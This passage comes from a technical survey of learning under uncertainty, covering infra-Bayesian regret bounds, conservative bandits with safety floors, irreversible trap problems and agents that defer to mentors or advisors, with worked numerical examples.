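If, in addition, competing hypotheses make predictions that differ by some minimum amount wherever the difference matters, regret grows only logarithmically.

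The condition on equations excludes many natural hypotheses. Kosoy warns that hypotheses which only limit an arm's expected reward, as H1 and H2 do, often have poor regret bounds. This causes no trouble with two arms. But suppose there are 1,000 arms, and under hypothesis i, arm i yields at least 0.6 while the others may yield as little as 0.2. The agent then has to test the arms one by one, and can lose 0.4 on each of 999 arms, because a low reward from one arm reveals nothing about the rest. With linear equations that share their parameters, results from one arm also narrow down the possible rewards of the others.

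The constants in the bound are large. They grow with the square of the number of parameters, and also when the outcomes that a hypothesis allows meet the edge of the set of all possible outcomes at a narrow angle. Even with two outcomes and one unknown probability, the bound computed with Kosoy's estimates of the constants falls below the largest possible regret only after several hundred million rounds. The result therefore establishes the rate of learning but gives little idea of how the algorithm would do in a game of ordinary length.

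### When a class of hypotheses is learnable

Appel and Kosoy ask more generally which classes of hypotheses an agent can learn. They call a class learnable if some algorithm keeps the worst-case regret over the class below a constant multiple of T^p after T rounds, for some p less than 1. Average regret per round then falls to zero at least as fast as T^(p−1).

The answer depends on a quantity called the decision-estimation coefficient. At any point in the game, the agent has an estimate of what each action would bring. Some hypotheses agree with this estimate on the actions the agent is likely to take, so further play gives the agent little evidence to distinguish them. The coefficient is the worst-case regret under such hypotheses when the agent chooses its action probabilities to minimize that regret. In the example with A and B, an agent that only plays A can't tell H1 from H2, and it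 earns 0.1 less per round than it could if H2 is true. Playing B with a small probability is enough to distinguish them, so the coefficient is small.

Write ε for the size of the disagreement that the agent may overlook. Appel and Kosoy prove that their algorithm's regret is at most

2T × (coefficient at ε) + α + 2Tδ, with ε = √(β/T).

Here β limits the total error of the agent's estimates, α limits the total amount by which they overstate its payoffs, and δ is the chance that either limit fails. The class is learnable if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε and the estimates are good enough. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can learn the class. The exact rate is still open. For example, when the coefficient shrinks like √ε, the best known upper bound grows as T^(3/4) and the lower bound as √T.

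The estimates come from a simulated betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor with some starting wealth, and the algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays constant on every possible outcome. If the odds kept conflicting with a true hypothesis, its bettor would eventually have more than all the money in the market, which is impossible, so the total conflict must stay small. The market also needs a pessimist who bets that payoffs will be lower than the odds imply. Suppose a true hypothesis guarantees at least 0.7 from an arm that really pays 0.8, and the market keeps predicting 0.9. This prediction is consistent with the hypothesis, so only the pessimist makes money from correcting it.

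The theory improves the known bounds in two settings. For problems like Kosoy's, with large but finite sets of actions and observations, regret still grows as √T, but the bound is now proportional to the number of parameters instead of its square. In the second setting, an agent moves between states over a series of episodes, and each action limits the possible next states and rewards without fixing their probabilities. With S states, A actions, episodes of length L and T episodes, the regret bound is √(L²S³AT), apart from logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). The new bound requires finite sets of states and actions and a limit on the expected total reward in an episode. Every episode also starts afresh, so falling into a trap harms only the current episode.

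This second setting gives a further reason to measure regret against a guarantee. Appel and Kosoy cite an earlier result that regret against the best policy in hindsight can grow exponentially with episode length, so an agent that aimed for that standard might need an impossibly long time to learn. The guarantee is a weaker standard that avoids this problem. However, their algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and they leave open whether any efficient algorithm can match its rate.

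### A maximin agent in practice

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee et al., 2026) describes the first working implementation of an infra-Bayesian agent for simple problems in which the state doesn't change. The agent can combine hypotheses by weighting them with probabilities or by pooling them without weights, and it picks the policy with the highest worst-case payoff. Its update rule records the value of outcomes that didn't occur, so its later choices stay consistent with its initial plan. When all uncertainty takes the form of ordinary probabilities, the agent should behave like a Bayesian one, and in four standard bandit problems its choices and regret matched a Bayesian agent's exactly.

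Another experiment has two arms whose chances of giving a reward of 1 can change every round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent always plays arm 2 because it guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.4. The agent's regret is at most 0.3 a round, when arm 1's chance is 0.7 and arm 2's is 0.4. Aryal and colleagues compare this agent with Bayesian agents that are each certain of one extreme case. Some of these always play arm 1, and their regret can reach 0.5 a round. The researchers acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose arm 2.

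Maximin doesn't minimize worst-case regret in this problem. An agent that plays arm 2 with probability 5/8 and arm 1 otherwise never has an expected regret above 0.19 a round. The infra-Bayesian agent also ignores its results, however often arm 1 does better. Aryal and colleagues defend this by arguing that an adversary could make arm 1 look attractive and then lower its payoff once the agent switched. That is a good reason not to rely completely on past results, but EXP3 faces the same adversary and still learns enough to do nearly as well as the better arm.

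They also test the agent on a version of Newcomb's problem, where a predictor puts $10 in a box only if it expects the agent not to take a second box, which holds $1. The agent takes only the first box when the predictor is right more than 55 per cent of the time and takes both otherwise, which is the best policy. It already knows the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it has nothing to learn.

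The most informative experiment has an arm that may be dangerous. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a "risky" world, the better arm also has a small chance of a loss of 1,000 on every pull. The infra-Bayesian agent pools safe and risky worlds without assigning them probabilities. The results below are for this agent and a Bayesian agent that always takes the action with the highest expected payoff. Regret is relative to an agent that knows the true world.

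| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0 | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |

Bayesian agents that used Thompson sampling, which draws a hypothesis at random from the agent's current beliefs and acts on it, did about as badly with the wrong prior. Their median regret was 595.

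The infra-Bayesian agent clearly did better than a Bayesian agent with a very wrong prior, but this advantage depends on the prior being that wrong. The reported regrets are consistent with runs of 100 rounds and a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe per pull. With those numbers, a Bayesian agent that has learned which arm gives a reward more often will avoid that arm as soon as the agent assigns risky worlds a probability above 4 per cent.

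In the rows for mostly safe worlds, the agent freezes. Its regret of 39.6 is what an agent gets if it plays the worse arm in 99 rounds out of 100. It soon learns from the payoffs which arm is better, but it uses this knowledge to avoid that arm. It could find out whether the world is safe only by playing the better arm many times, which it won't do because it plans for the worst case.

In a game of 100 rounds, minimax regret would hardly do better than maximin, because a catastrophe is much worse than a missed reward. An agent that plays the better arm until the first catastrophe has an expected regret of up to 960 in a risky world, whereas avoiding the arm adds 0.4 to regret each round in a safe one. In games longer than 2,400 rounds, avoidance has the higher worst-case regret, so minimax regret favors trying the arm, but a maximin agent that pools the two kinds of world still wouldn't test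 it.

Aryal and colleagues note that their agent handles only finite sets of outcomes and small sets of hypotheses, and that its regret still grows in proportion to the length of the game. The experiments therefore test maximin over pooled hypotheses, not algorithms such as IUCB, which treat each hypothesis separately and have to explore.

### The hot stove

Critics of the theory have found a gap in what low infra-Bayesian regret ensures. Suppose an agent has touched a stove many times and always burnt its hand. It has no model of the weather, which may be good or bad for any reason. One would expect the agent to avoid the stove whatever the weather, but it can touch the stove again after a run of good days and still have low regret.

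Suppose a good day is worth 1, a bad day 0 and a burn −0.3. Under the hypothesis that the stove always burns and the weather can do anything, the agent can guarantee a total of 0 by never touching the stove. A policy that touches the stove whenever the agent's total is at least 0.3 guarantees the same. If every day is bad, the agent never touches the stove and ends with 0. If some days are good, the burns never bring the total below 0. The policy's infra-Bayesian regret is therefore zero, although ten good days could lead to 33 burns.

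The infra-Bayesian benchmark is always calculated for the worst weather, so better weather gives the agent a surplus that it can waste without falling below the benchmark. Savage's regret doesn't have this gap because his comparator faces the same weather as the agent. The value of the good days cancels out, and every burn adds 0.3 to the regret.

Adding hypotheses would reduce the surplus. If the agent also considers the hypothesis that at least every second day is good, the guarantee rises to 0.5 a day, and if exactly every second day is good, no surplus is left for burns. It is hard to cover all the good luck an agent might have. A hypothesis that the weather is good "on average" has to specify a period. If the period is fixed, longer and longer spells of good and bad weather will eventually refute the hypothesis. If the period is the agent's whole life, testing the hypothesis might take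 a large part of that life.

A defender of the theory can reply that an agent that touches the stove is exploring, by testing hypotheses under which doing so is sometimes beneficial. The defender can add that early chemists must have looked just as foolish. The critics answer that the agent in their example has finished exploring, because it has already learned that the stove burns.

A stronger reply is that low regret is only a minimum standard, and natural algorithms exceed it. IUCB, for example, only plays an arm that is best under some hypothesis it hasn't discarded, so good weather alone wouldn't make it return to the stove. This answers the objection for IUCB, but an agent produced by another training process might meet the regret bound and still have the fault.

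One could therefore require not just low regret but also that the agent's policy stay optimal when a little random noise is added to the hypothesis. If every day had a small chance of being good whatever Nature did, a policy of touching the stove when the agent has good luck would lose something even in the worst case, so this requirement would exclude it. But several hypotheses can be true at once, and they can conflict. The hypothesis that the weather can do anything may be true together with a more precise one, under which touching the stove brings good weather. Leaving the stove alone is optimal under the first and touching it is optimal under the second, so no policy can satisfy the requirement for both. A defender may have to accept that an agent with a rich enough set of hypotheses never finishes learning about the stove, since some hypothesis always remains under which touching it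 would help.

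## Exploring without falling far below a known baseline

The agent in the stove example wasted the surplus it earned in good weather. An agent can instead use a surplus to try unknown options, and if it has none, it can build one up first. This combines parts of both rules, because the agent keeps its payoff above a guaranteed floor and otherwise tries to minimise regret. The approach works if a failed trial loses only that round's payoff, which later earnings can replace, but not if a trial can do lasting harm.

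EXP3 keeps regret low but has no such floor. It starts by playing each arm with equal probability, so if a known arm pays 0.5 and the only other arm pays 0, its expected payoff in round 1 is half of what the known arm pays. In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) imagine a company that can't accept such a loss. Its website brings in steady revenue, and other designs might bring in more. But the company needs the cash and can't afford to be more than 10 per cent short of what the current design would have earned at any point.

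### Saving up for a trial

Let μ₀ be the known arm's payoff per round and α the share of it that the agent may lose. Wu and colleagues require that, after every round t, the agent's total payoff be at least (1 − α)μ₀t. The exploration budget is the amount by which the total exceeds this floor.

Suppose the known arm yields 0.5 a round, α is 0.1, and a trial of the unknown arm may yield 0. The floor then rises by 0.45 a round. Each round on the known arm adds 0.05 to the budget, and a trial that yields 0 subtracts 0.45. The agent can therefore try the unknown arm after nine rounds on the known arm. If the trial fails, the budget returns to zero and the agent needs another nine rounds on the known arm, so repeated failures limit it to one trial in ten rounds. If the first trial yields 1, the budget rises to 1, which covers two failures in a row.

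In general, the agent needs (1 − α)/α safe rounds for each trial that may pay 0. The last column below gives the regret from the first wait if the unknown arm always pays 1.

| Share α the agent may lose | Safe rounds before the first trial | Trials if all of them fail | Regret from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 round in 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 1 round in 10 | 4.5 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 1 round in 100 | 49.5 |
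| 0 | never tries | none | 0.5T |

At α = 0, the agent never leaves the known arm. Playing that arm adds nothing to the budget, and the agent can't earn a surplus from another arm without trying it first. This floor is stricter than maximin, which counts only the final total. If one of two unknown arms is sure to yield 1, a maximin agent explores, but an agent with α = 0 may not, because its first trial could put it below the floor for a round.

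For any α above zero, the wait has a fixed length. If the unknown arm always pays the same amount, one trial is enough to learn its value, and the worst regret at α = 0.1 is 4.5 however long the game is. Knowing that the unknown arm pays at least 0.4 shortens the wait to one safe round.

Wu and colleagues also consider a floor on the expected total. At α = 0.1, the agent could then pick one of the first ten rounds at random for its trial, which halves the regret from waiting to 2.25. But if the unknown arm pays 0, nine out of ten such agents will drop below the original floor, because they try the arm before they have saved enough.

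### Conservative UCB

When payoffs are noisy, the agent learns little from one trial and has to budget for many. Wu and colleagues first describe a simple method, BudgetFirst. The agent plays the known arm until its budget covers the most that UCB, the optimistic algorithm mentioned earlier, could lose over the whole game. Then it runs UCB. If UCB could lose 200, the agent needs 4,000 rounds to save that much at 0.05 a round, and it loses up to 0.5 in each of them if the unknown arm is better.

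Their main algorithm, Conservative UCB, alternates between saving and exploring. In each round it takes four steps:

1. Compute a confidence interval for the average payoff of each unknown arm.
2. Pick the arm with the highest upper limit, as UCB would.
3. Compute what the budget would be after playing this arm, valuing every pull of an unknown arm, past or planned, at the lower limit of its interval.
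4. Play the arm if this budget is not negative, and the known arm otherwise.

Suppose the agent has pulled an unknown arm 1,000 times, and the arm's interval runs from 0.40 to 0.70. The algorithm values each pull at 0.40, which is 0.05 below the floor, so these pulls use up the budget built up over 1,000 safe rounds. If later results raise the lower limit to 0.50, the algorithm revalues all the earlier pulls, and each one now adds 0.05 to the budget instead of using up 0.05.

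With K unknown arms and T rounds, the regret grows no faster than

√(KTL) + KL/(αμ₀),

where L is a factor that grows only logarithmically with T. The first term is what UCB has without a floor, and the second is the extra cost of the floor. BudgetFirst instead multiplies the first term by up to 1/(αμ₀), which is 20 in the example. Leaving out constants and L, the second term is the larger one for about the first 400 rounds per unknown arm at α = 0.1, and for the first 40,000 at α = 0.01. After that the floor adds little. The cost is also small when the known arm is close to the best one, since the agent then loses little while it saves.

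Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case, even if the floor applies only at the end of the game. Their lower bound has the same two terms, apart from constants and the factor L. If α shrinks as fast as 1/T, the agent is allowed only a fixed loss over the whole game, a case they call "trivially hard". With 10,000 rounds and α = 1/10,000, a single failed trial uses up the allowed loss.

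In simulations, the known arm's mean reward was 0.5, one other arm's was 0.6, and three others' were 0.4. With α = 0.1, Conservative UCB's average regret eventually came close to that of ordinary UCB. Another algorithm, which has to meet the floor only at the end, also had low regret, but it fell below the floor in the early rounds.

The guarantee holds with high probability and covers only the average payoffs of the arms played, so in practice bad luck can still push the actual total below the floor. Du, Wang and Huang (2020), in *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems*, apply the floor to the payoffs the agent actually receives and find that the extra regret this causes need not grow with T.

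When an adversary sets the unknown arms' payoffs, Wu and colleagues use the rule from the worked example. The agent assumes that the next trial will pay 0, and it follows an adversarial bandit algorithm only when the budget can absorb that payoff. The floor then holds with certainty, but the extra regret in their bound grows with 1/(αμ₀)² instead of 1/(αμ₀). In the example, this factor is 400 instead of 20. They leave open whether the increase is unavoidable.

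### Other floors and baselines

Some recent work applies the floor to each round separately. In *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025), several agents cooperate under such a rule, and *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) requires every action to earn at least a share 1 − α of the baseline's reward. Reward saved in earlier rounds no longer counts towards the floor, so the agent in the worked example could never try the unknown arm. An agent can still explore if it can take small steps away from the baseline. For example, a planner who gives an untested therapy to one patient in ten keeps at least 90 per cent of the standard therapy's success rate in every group. Both papers study linear bandits, where actions close to the baseline have similar rewards.

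The baseline's payoff may also be uncertain. Suppose the estimate is 0.50 for the baseline and 0.55 for an alternative, and each may be off by 0.1. If the agent treats the two errors separately, it must allow for the alternative being 0.15 worse. But if both errors have the same source, such as a seasonal dip in demand, they cancel, and the alternative is 0.05 better. Cheng (2026), in *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines*, therefore bounds the difference directly. In Cheng's experiments, the agent fell back on the baseline much less often.

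*SHPRR* (2026) studies an agent that must identify the best arm while keeping its total shortfall against a baseline within a fixed budget, but can't fall back on playing the baseline itself. With a baseline of 0.5 and a budget of 5, ten payoffs of 0 in a row use up the whole budget, and only payoffs above 0.5 can restore it.

### Losing at most a constant

If an agent must earn at least 90 per cent of the baseline's reward, the loss it is allowed grows with the length of the game. In *Best of Both Worlds*, Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025) ask whether an agent can keep its expected loss below a constant, relative to a chosen strategy (a fixed set of probabilities for the actions), and still have low hindsight regret.

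Suppose a win at rock-paper-scissors is worth 1 point, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. Playing each move with probability 1/3 guarantees an average of 0.5 per round, which is the maximin value of the game, but it averages no more than that even against an opponent who always plays rock. The learning algorithm EXP3 would learn to play paper against that opponent. Against a stronger one, though, its total over T rounds may fall short of the total that random play guarantees, by an amount that grows as √T.

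The algorithm of Müller and colleagues has a regret of at most 1 against the chosen strategy. Against every fixed strategy, its regret grows no faster than √T/δ, apart from logarithmic factors, where δ is the lowest probability that the chosen strategy gives to any action. In rock-paper-scissors, δ is 1/3. The algorithm mixes the chosen strategy with a learner much like EXP3:

1. Give the learner a weight of 1/R, where R is an upper bound on its regret, and the chosen strategy the rest.
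2. In each round, draw an action from this mixture, and estimate the losses of all actions as EXP3 does.
3. When the estimates put the chosen strategy more than 2R behind the best fixed strategy, double the learner's weight and restart the learner. Repeat until the weight reaches 1.

The loss stays below 1 because earlier gains offset each increase in risk. In one phase between restarts, the learner falls at most R behind any fixed strategy, so with a weight of 1/R the agent loses at most 1 against the chosen strategy. If the phase ends, the chosen strategy is 2R behind the best one and the learner is at most R behind it. The learner is then at least R ahead of the chosen strategy, so the agent has gained at least 1. The agent risks 2 in the next phase, having gained 1, and 4 in the phase after that, having gained 3 in total. Conservative bandits also use earlier gains to offset risk, but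 here the gains come from beating the baseline.

This protection makes the agent slow. For rock-paper-scissors over 10,000 rounds, R is about 445. Against an opponent who always plays rock, the chosen strategy falls behind paper by 0.5 a round, so each phase lasts about 1,780 rounds, and the learner's weight is only 7 per cent after all 10,000 rounds. EXP3's regret in this game would be at most about 257. In a game of a million rounds, the learner's weight reaches 100 per cent after about 230,000.

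In experiments with three-card Kuhn poker, the learner took over much sooner. Over 1,000 rounds, neither the maximin strategy nor the new algorithm lost money, while an ordinary low-regret learner lost to both. Against an opponent who bluffed whenever he held the lowest card, the maximin strategy won nothing extra, while the new algorithm played cautiously at first and then exploited the mistake almost fully. The new algorithm did only slightly better than maximin against an opponent who played at random a fifth of the time. Müller and colleagues add that an opponent who reacts might switch to a better strategy once the agent starts to exploit him, so low hindsight regret doesn't ensure a gain.

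The algorithm needs to know the number of rounds, T, in advance. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) removes this requirement by also adjusting R as the game goes on. The new algorithm's regret against the chosen strategy grows logarithmically with T, and its bound for rock-paper-scissors over 10,000 rounds is 38 instead of 1. It also learns faster when payoffs come from fixed distributions and one action is best. The agent may choose several arms at once, such as the links of a route through a network, and sees the loss on each. The chosen strategy then has to use every link some of the time, but it doesn't have to use every route.

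### When the baseline is a single safe arm

The algorithm of Müller and colleagues relies on δ being above zero. Until the learner takes over, the chosen strategy keeps at least half the weight, so the agent plays every action with a probability of at least δ/2 and keeps learning about all of them. These trials add no regret against the chosen strategy because that strategy makes them too.

Always playing a single safe arm provides no such trials, because every other action has probability zero, so the theorem doesn't apply. When a game's maximin strategy leaves out some actions, Müller and colleagues suggest running the algorithm on the remaining ones, as they did in Kuhn poker. With a single safe arm, only that arm would remain, and the agent would keep playing it.

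No other algorithm can avoid this when payoffs are noisy. Suppose an agent may lose at most B against the safe arm. To detect that another arm differs from it by ε, the agent needs roughly 1/ε² trials. If the other arm is worse, the agent loses about 1/ε during those trials, so it can stay within its limit only by ignoring differences smaller than about 1/B. If the other arm is better by 1/B, the agent will probably miss the difference and lose about T/B. Lattimore (2015) proves in *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits* that with K arms, a regret of at most B against one arm forces a regret of order KT/B against some other arm. If B is constant, that regret grows in proportion to T.

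Hu and colleagues prove a lower bound for a game with a safe arm that always pays 0.5 and one unknown arm that pays 0 or 1. If an agent may lose at most B relative to the safe arm over T rounds, then either B is at least √T/30 or the agent's regret is at least T/(330B) in some environment. For B = 1 and a million rounds, the worst-case regret is therefore at least about 3,030, and this bound doubles when the number of rounds doubles.

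Lattimore points out that the lower bound fails when payoffs have no noise, because a single trial then shows which arm is better. The bound also depends on the agent seeing only the payoff of the arm it plays. If the agent saw every arm's payoff, it could keep its regret against a single safe arm constant with almost no increase in its regret against the others.

Conservative bandits avoid the problem because their allowance grows with the number of rounds. Müller and colleagues object that the agent may then lose a fixed share of the baseline's payoff in every round. The floor permits this, but Conservative UCB's regret bound rules it out in long games, since the agent can't fall further behind the baseline than behind the best arm.

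A designer could also change the baseline, for example to a strategy that plays the safe arm 99 per cent of the time and the unknown arm 1 per cent. Then δ is 0.01 and the theorem applies. But if the unknown arm yields 0, this baseline earns 50 less than the safe arm over 10,000 rounds, so the agent's guarantee falls from 5,000 to 4,949. The designer has again allowed a loss of about 1 per cent so that the agent can explore.

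Such a small δ also slows learning. The regret bound is of order 100√T, which is useless in a game of 10,000 rounds. Müller and colleagues prove that some slowing is unavoidable. For some chosen strategies, any algorithm with constant regret against the strategy has worst-case regret of order at least √(T/δ), or 10√T here. Apart from logarithmic factors, their algorithm reaches this rate for payoffs from fixed distributions, and the algorithm of Hu and colleagues reaches it for adversarial payoffs. However, the regret of Hu and colleagues' algorithm against the chosen strategy is logarithmic in T instead of constant.

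## Options whose harm cannot be undone

An exploration budget covers losses that later rewards can make up for. Suppose instead that an agent has a known arm that gives a reward of 0.5 per round and a button that it can press only once. Pressing the button permanently removes the known arm. From that round on, the agent gets either 1 every round or, if the button is a trap, 0 every round, and it can't tell beforehand which.

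### One press in T rounds

If the button is a trap and the agent presses it in round t, the agent loses 0.5 in that round and every later one, so its regret is 0.5(T − t + 1). If the button is good, the agent misses 0.5 only in each earlier round, so its regret is 0.5(t − 1). The two regrets add up to 0.5T for any t, even if the agent never presses, so waiting reduces one by exactly as much as it increases the other. For T = 10,000, the sum is 5,000.

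| Policy | Regret if the button is a trap | Regret if it is good | Guaranteed expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never press | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Press in round 1 | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Press in round 1 with probability 1/2, otherwise never | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Press after 5,000 rounds | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

Maximin picks the first policy. The last two policies both achieve the lowest possible worst-case regret, 0.25T, so minimax regret ranks an even chance of losing everything equally with the certainty of keeping half. When the agent could go back after trying an unknown arm, its worst-case regret stayed below 0.5 however long the game was.

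With other payoffs, the earlier bandit formula for a one-round game gives the probability of pressing in round 1. The agent still learns which environment it is in, but too late to act on that knowledge, so the whole game counts as a single large round.

An exploration budget hardly helps. An agent that must keep 90 per cent of the known arm's total can't risk the button until it has played nine tenths of the game. Random exploration is worse, since an agent that presses with 1 per cent probability each round will almost certainly have pressed within 1,000 rounds.

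### Why no learner has sublinear regret

A learner has sublinear regret if its average regret per round falls to zero as the game gets longer. Here no learner can achieve this in both environments. Until it presses the button, the agent sees a payoff of 0.5 in every round, so its chance of pressing in any given round must be the same whether the button is good or a trap. The average of its two regrets is therefore 0.25T for every policy, so the larger of the two is at least 0.25T. The regret from gathering information grows in proportion to the length of the game here, whereas in the ordinary bandit it was fixed or grew more slowly than the game.

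*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with no safe option. One action gives a reward of 1 for as long as the agent keeps taking it, the other leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever, and in a second environment the two actions are swapped. Every algorithm has linear regret in at least one of the two environments. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls a similar example "Heaven or Hell". A maximin agent would toss a coin here too, because the best attainable reward is the same in both environments. It refuses the button only because pressing it could lose the known arm's reward.

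Most theorems about reinforcement learning avoid the problem by assumption. Some assume that the agent can recover from any error, and others return it to the starting state after each episode. Still others measure regret only from the agent's current position. Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent in the trap succeeds by this last measure, because every action there gives a reward of 0 and so none is better than the one it takes. Kosoy adds that algorithms that achieve low regret in this sense for sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

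### What each verdict values

As in Manski's treatment problem, minimax regret gives equal weight to losses from a bad option and losses from waiting. If each unit lost in the trap instead counts nine times as much as a unit lost by waiting, the probability of pressing drops from 1/2 to 1/10. This is equivalent to setting the trap's payoff at −4 per round. Maximin still gives no weight to the gain missed by waiting.

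Neither rule accounts for how likely a trap is. If only one button in a million were good, a minimax-regret agent would still press half the time. That seems indefensible when the odds are known, and a designer who knows them should use them. The hard cases are those where nobody has reliable odds and other people would bear the harm.

A better argument for caution than maximin's is that an agent that leaves the button alone can still press it later, when someone may know more. Suppose the agent will be told after k rounds whether the button is a trap. Minimax regret then also favours waiting if k is small compared with T. Waiting loses at most 0.5k, and an agent following the rule presses immediately with probability only k/(T + k). For k = 10 and T = 1,000, this is about 1 per cent, and the worst-case regret is about 5 instead of 250.

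Sometimes the agent can obtain this knowledge by exposing only a few people to the risk. A planner with 10,000 patients can give an irreversible treatment to ten of them and learn from the results, though those ten will be badly harmed if it fails. Where a single press affects everyone, the agent needs another source of knowledge, and the designs below use a helper, which the literature calls a mentor or an advisor.

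### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, apply maximin to a set of environments that changes with the evidence. Their agent starts with a list of world-models, each with a prior probability. The list may be infinite as long as one can number its entries, and it must include the true environment. The agent updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule and repeats four steps:

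1. Keep the most probable models, starting from the top, until their total probability exceeds a number β, such as 0.95.
2. Find the policy with the highest worst-case value over these models, where value is the expected discounted reward on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. Draw one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from current beliefs, and compute what that mentor would earn in that world.
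4. If this beats the worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if the worst-case value is 0, let the mentor choose the action. Otherwise follow the policy from step 2.

Suppose the agent assigns a 50% chance to the button being good and, independently, a 50% chance to the mentor pressing it if asked. With β at 0.95, step 1 keeps both world-models, so the agent's own policy is to play the known arm, which is worth 0.5. In a quarter of its draws, the agent draws both a good button and a mentor who presses it, which is worth 1. If the margin is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2, the agent defers in a quarter of those cases, or one round in sixteen.

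If the mentor then presses, the agent learns what the button does. If the mentor plays the known arm, the agent learns that this mentor doesn't press and has no further reason to ask. The agent won't press the button itself as long as it gives the trap a probability of at least 5 per cent, so the mentor does the exploring and the agent decides when a demonstration might be worth having.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually becomes at least as valuable as the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero. Their safety theorem covers any event that has never happened before and that a program could recognise within certain limits on time and memory. A sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause such an event. The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it.

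The proof pairs the true environment with a variant that makes the same predictions until the event happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. Because their predictions match before the event, the variant's probability stays a fixed fraction of the true model's. If β is high enough, the variant always stays in the set of plausible models. Causing the event then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent does something else or defers.

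The agent may need to be extremely pessimistic. The chance that it causes the event is at most (1 − β)/(c × w), where w is the initial probability of the true model and c is the variant's probability as a share of w. If w is 0.5 and c is 0.001, this bound guarantees a chance of at most 1 per cent only when β is at least 0.999995. Cohen and Hutter note that letting the mentor choose every action for a period would raise w before the agent takes over.

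The same argument applies to beneficial events, so an agent pessimistic enough to avoid an unprecedented disaster may also refuse an unprecedented cure until the mentor has tried it. The agent can still do more than imitate. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between actions with rewards of 1 and 0.5, and the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time. Cohen and Hutter expect larger gains where people overlook patterns that are 99 per cent certain given the data, but their argument for this is only informal.

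The guarantees don't limit how long the agent takes to match the mentor, and in general the agent's beliefs are too hard to compute. The performance result compares the agent's policy with the mentor's from the agent's current position, so it doesn't rule out that the agent has already fallen into a trap. Only the safety theorem can do that, and it covers only first occurrences. Once the mentor has caused an accident, the theorem no longer guarantees that the agent won't cause another, although by then the agent has seen the consequences.

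### Delegating to an advisor who avoids traps

Kosoy makes a stronger assumption about the advisor, which allows a regret bound against the best policy. The advisor must be "ε-sane", meaning that in every state it must never take an action that destroys long-term value and must have a probability above ε of taking an action that is best in the long run.

These conditions are enough to solve the button problem. Suppose the advisor presses a good button with probability 0.1 in each round and never presses a trap. Over 10,000 rounds, the agent can delegate up to 88 times and give up on the button if the advisor hasn't pressed it by then. If the button is a trap, the agent has no regret. If it is good, the advisor presses it after about nine rounds on average, and the chance that it doesn't press it within 88 rounds is below 1 in 10,000. The expected regret is about 5, compared with 2,500 without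 an advisor.

Kosoy's general algorithm works with a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and the advisor. At the start of each time interval, the agent draws a hypothesis from its current beliefs and plans to follow the best policy for it. The agent discards hypotheses that become very improbable. Before each action, it checks whether, under every remaining hypothesis, the advisor has some chance of taking that action in the current state. If so, the action must be safe, because a sane advisor never enters a trap. If not, the agent delegates to the advisor and learns from what the advisor does.

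The agent's effective horizon, H, is 1 divided by the share of value a reward loses with each round of delay. The regret grows no faster than H^(3/4), and the number of delegations grows like H^(1/4). Ignoring constants, a horizon of a million rounds gives a regret bound of about 32,000 and about 32 delegations.

The constants are large, however. With ten hypotheses, two actions and ε = 0.1, the regret bound falls below the largest possible regret only for horizons above about 28 million rounds, even if the theorem's unspecified constant is as low as 1. The analysis also requires finite sets of states and actions.

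The advisor can be far from optimal. In an ordinary bandit problem no arm is a trap, so even an advisor who picks arms at random is sane for a small enough ε. An agent that always delegated to such an advisor would have linear regret. The agent needs the advisor only to show which actions are safe, and can then learn which of those give the highest reward.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

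A robot or a surgeon rarely meets the same situation twice, so an agent can't ask about every state once and remember the answers. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that has to judge whether a new situation is similar to an earlier one. In each round it sees an input, such as an X-ray, and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what to do. The payoff is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe in that round, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of getting through the whole game without one. The agent never observes these payoffs. Regret is the mentor's probability of getting through the whole game without a catastrophe minus the agent's.

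"Local generalization" is the assumption that the action a mentor would take for one input is almost as safe for a nearby input as the action the mentor would take there. For example, an action that suits a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should be about as safe for a 3.1 mm spot.

This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that the worst-case regret approaches 1, the highest possible value, if the agent never asks questions or if the number it asks grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

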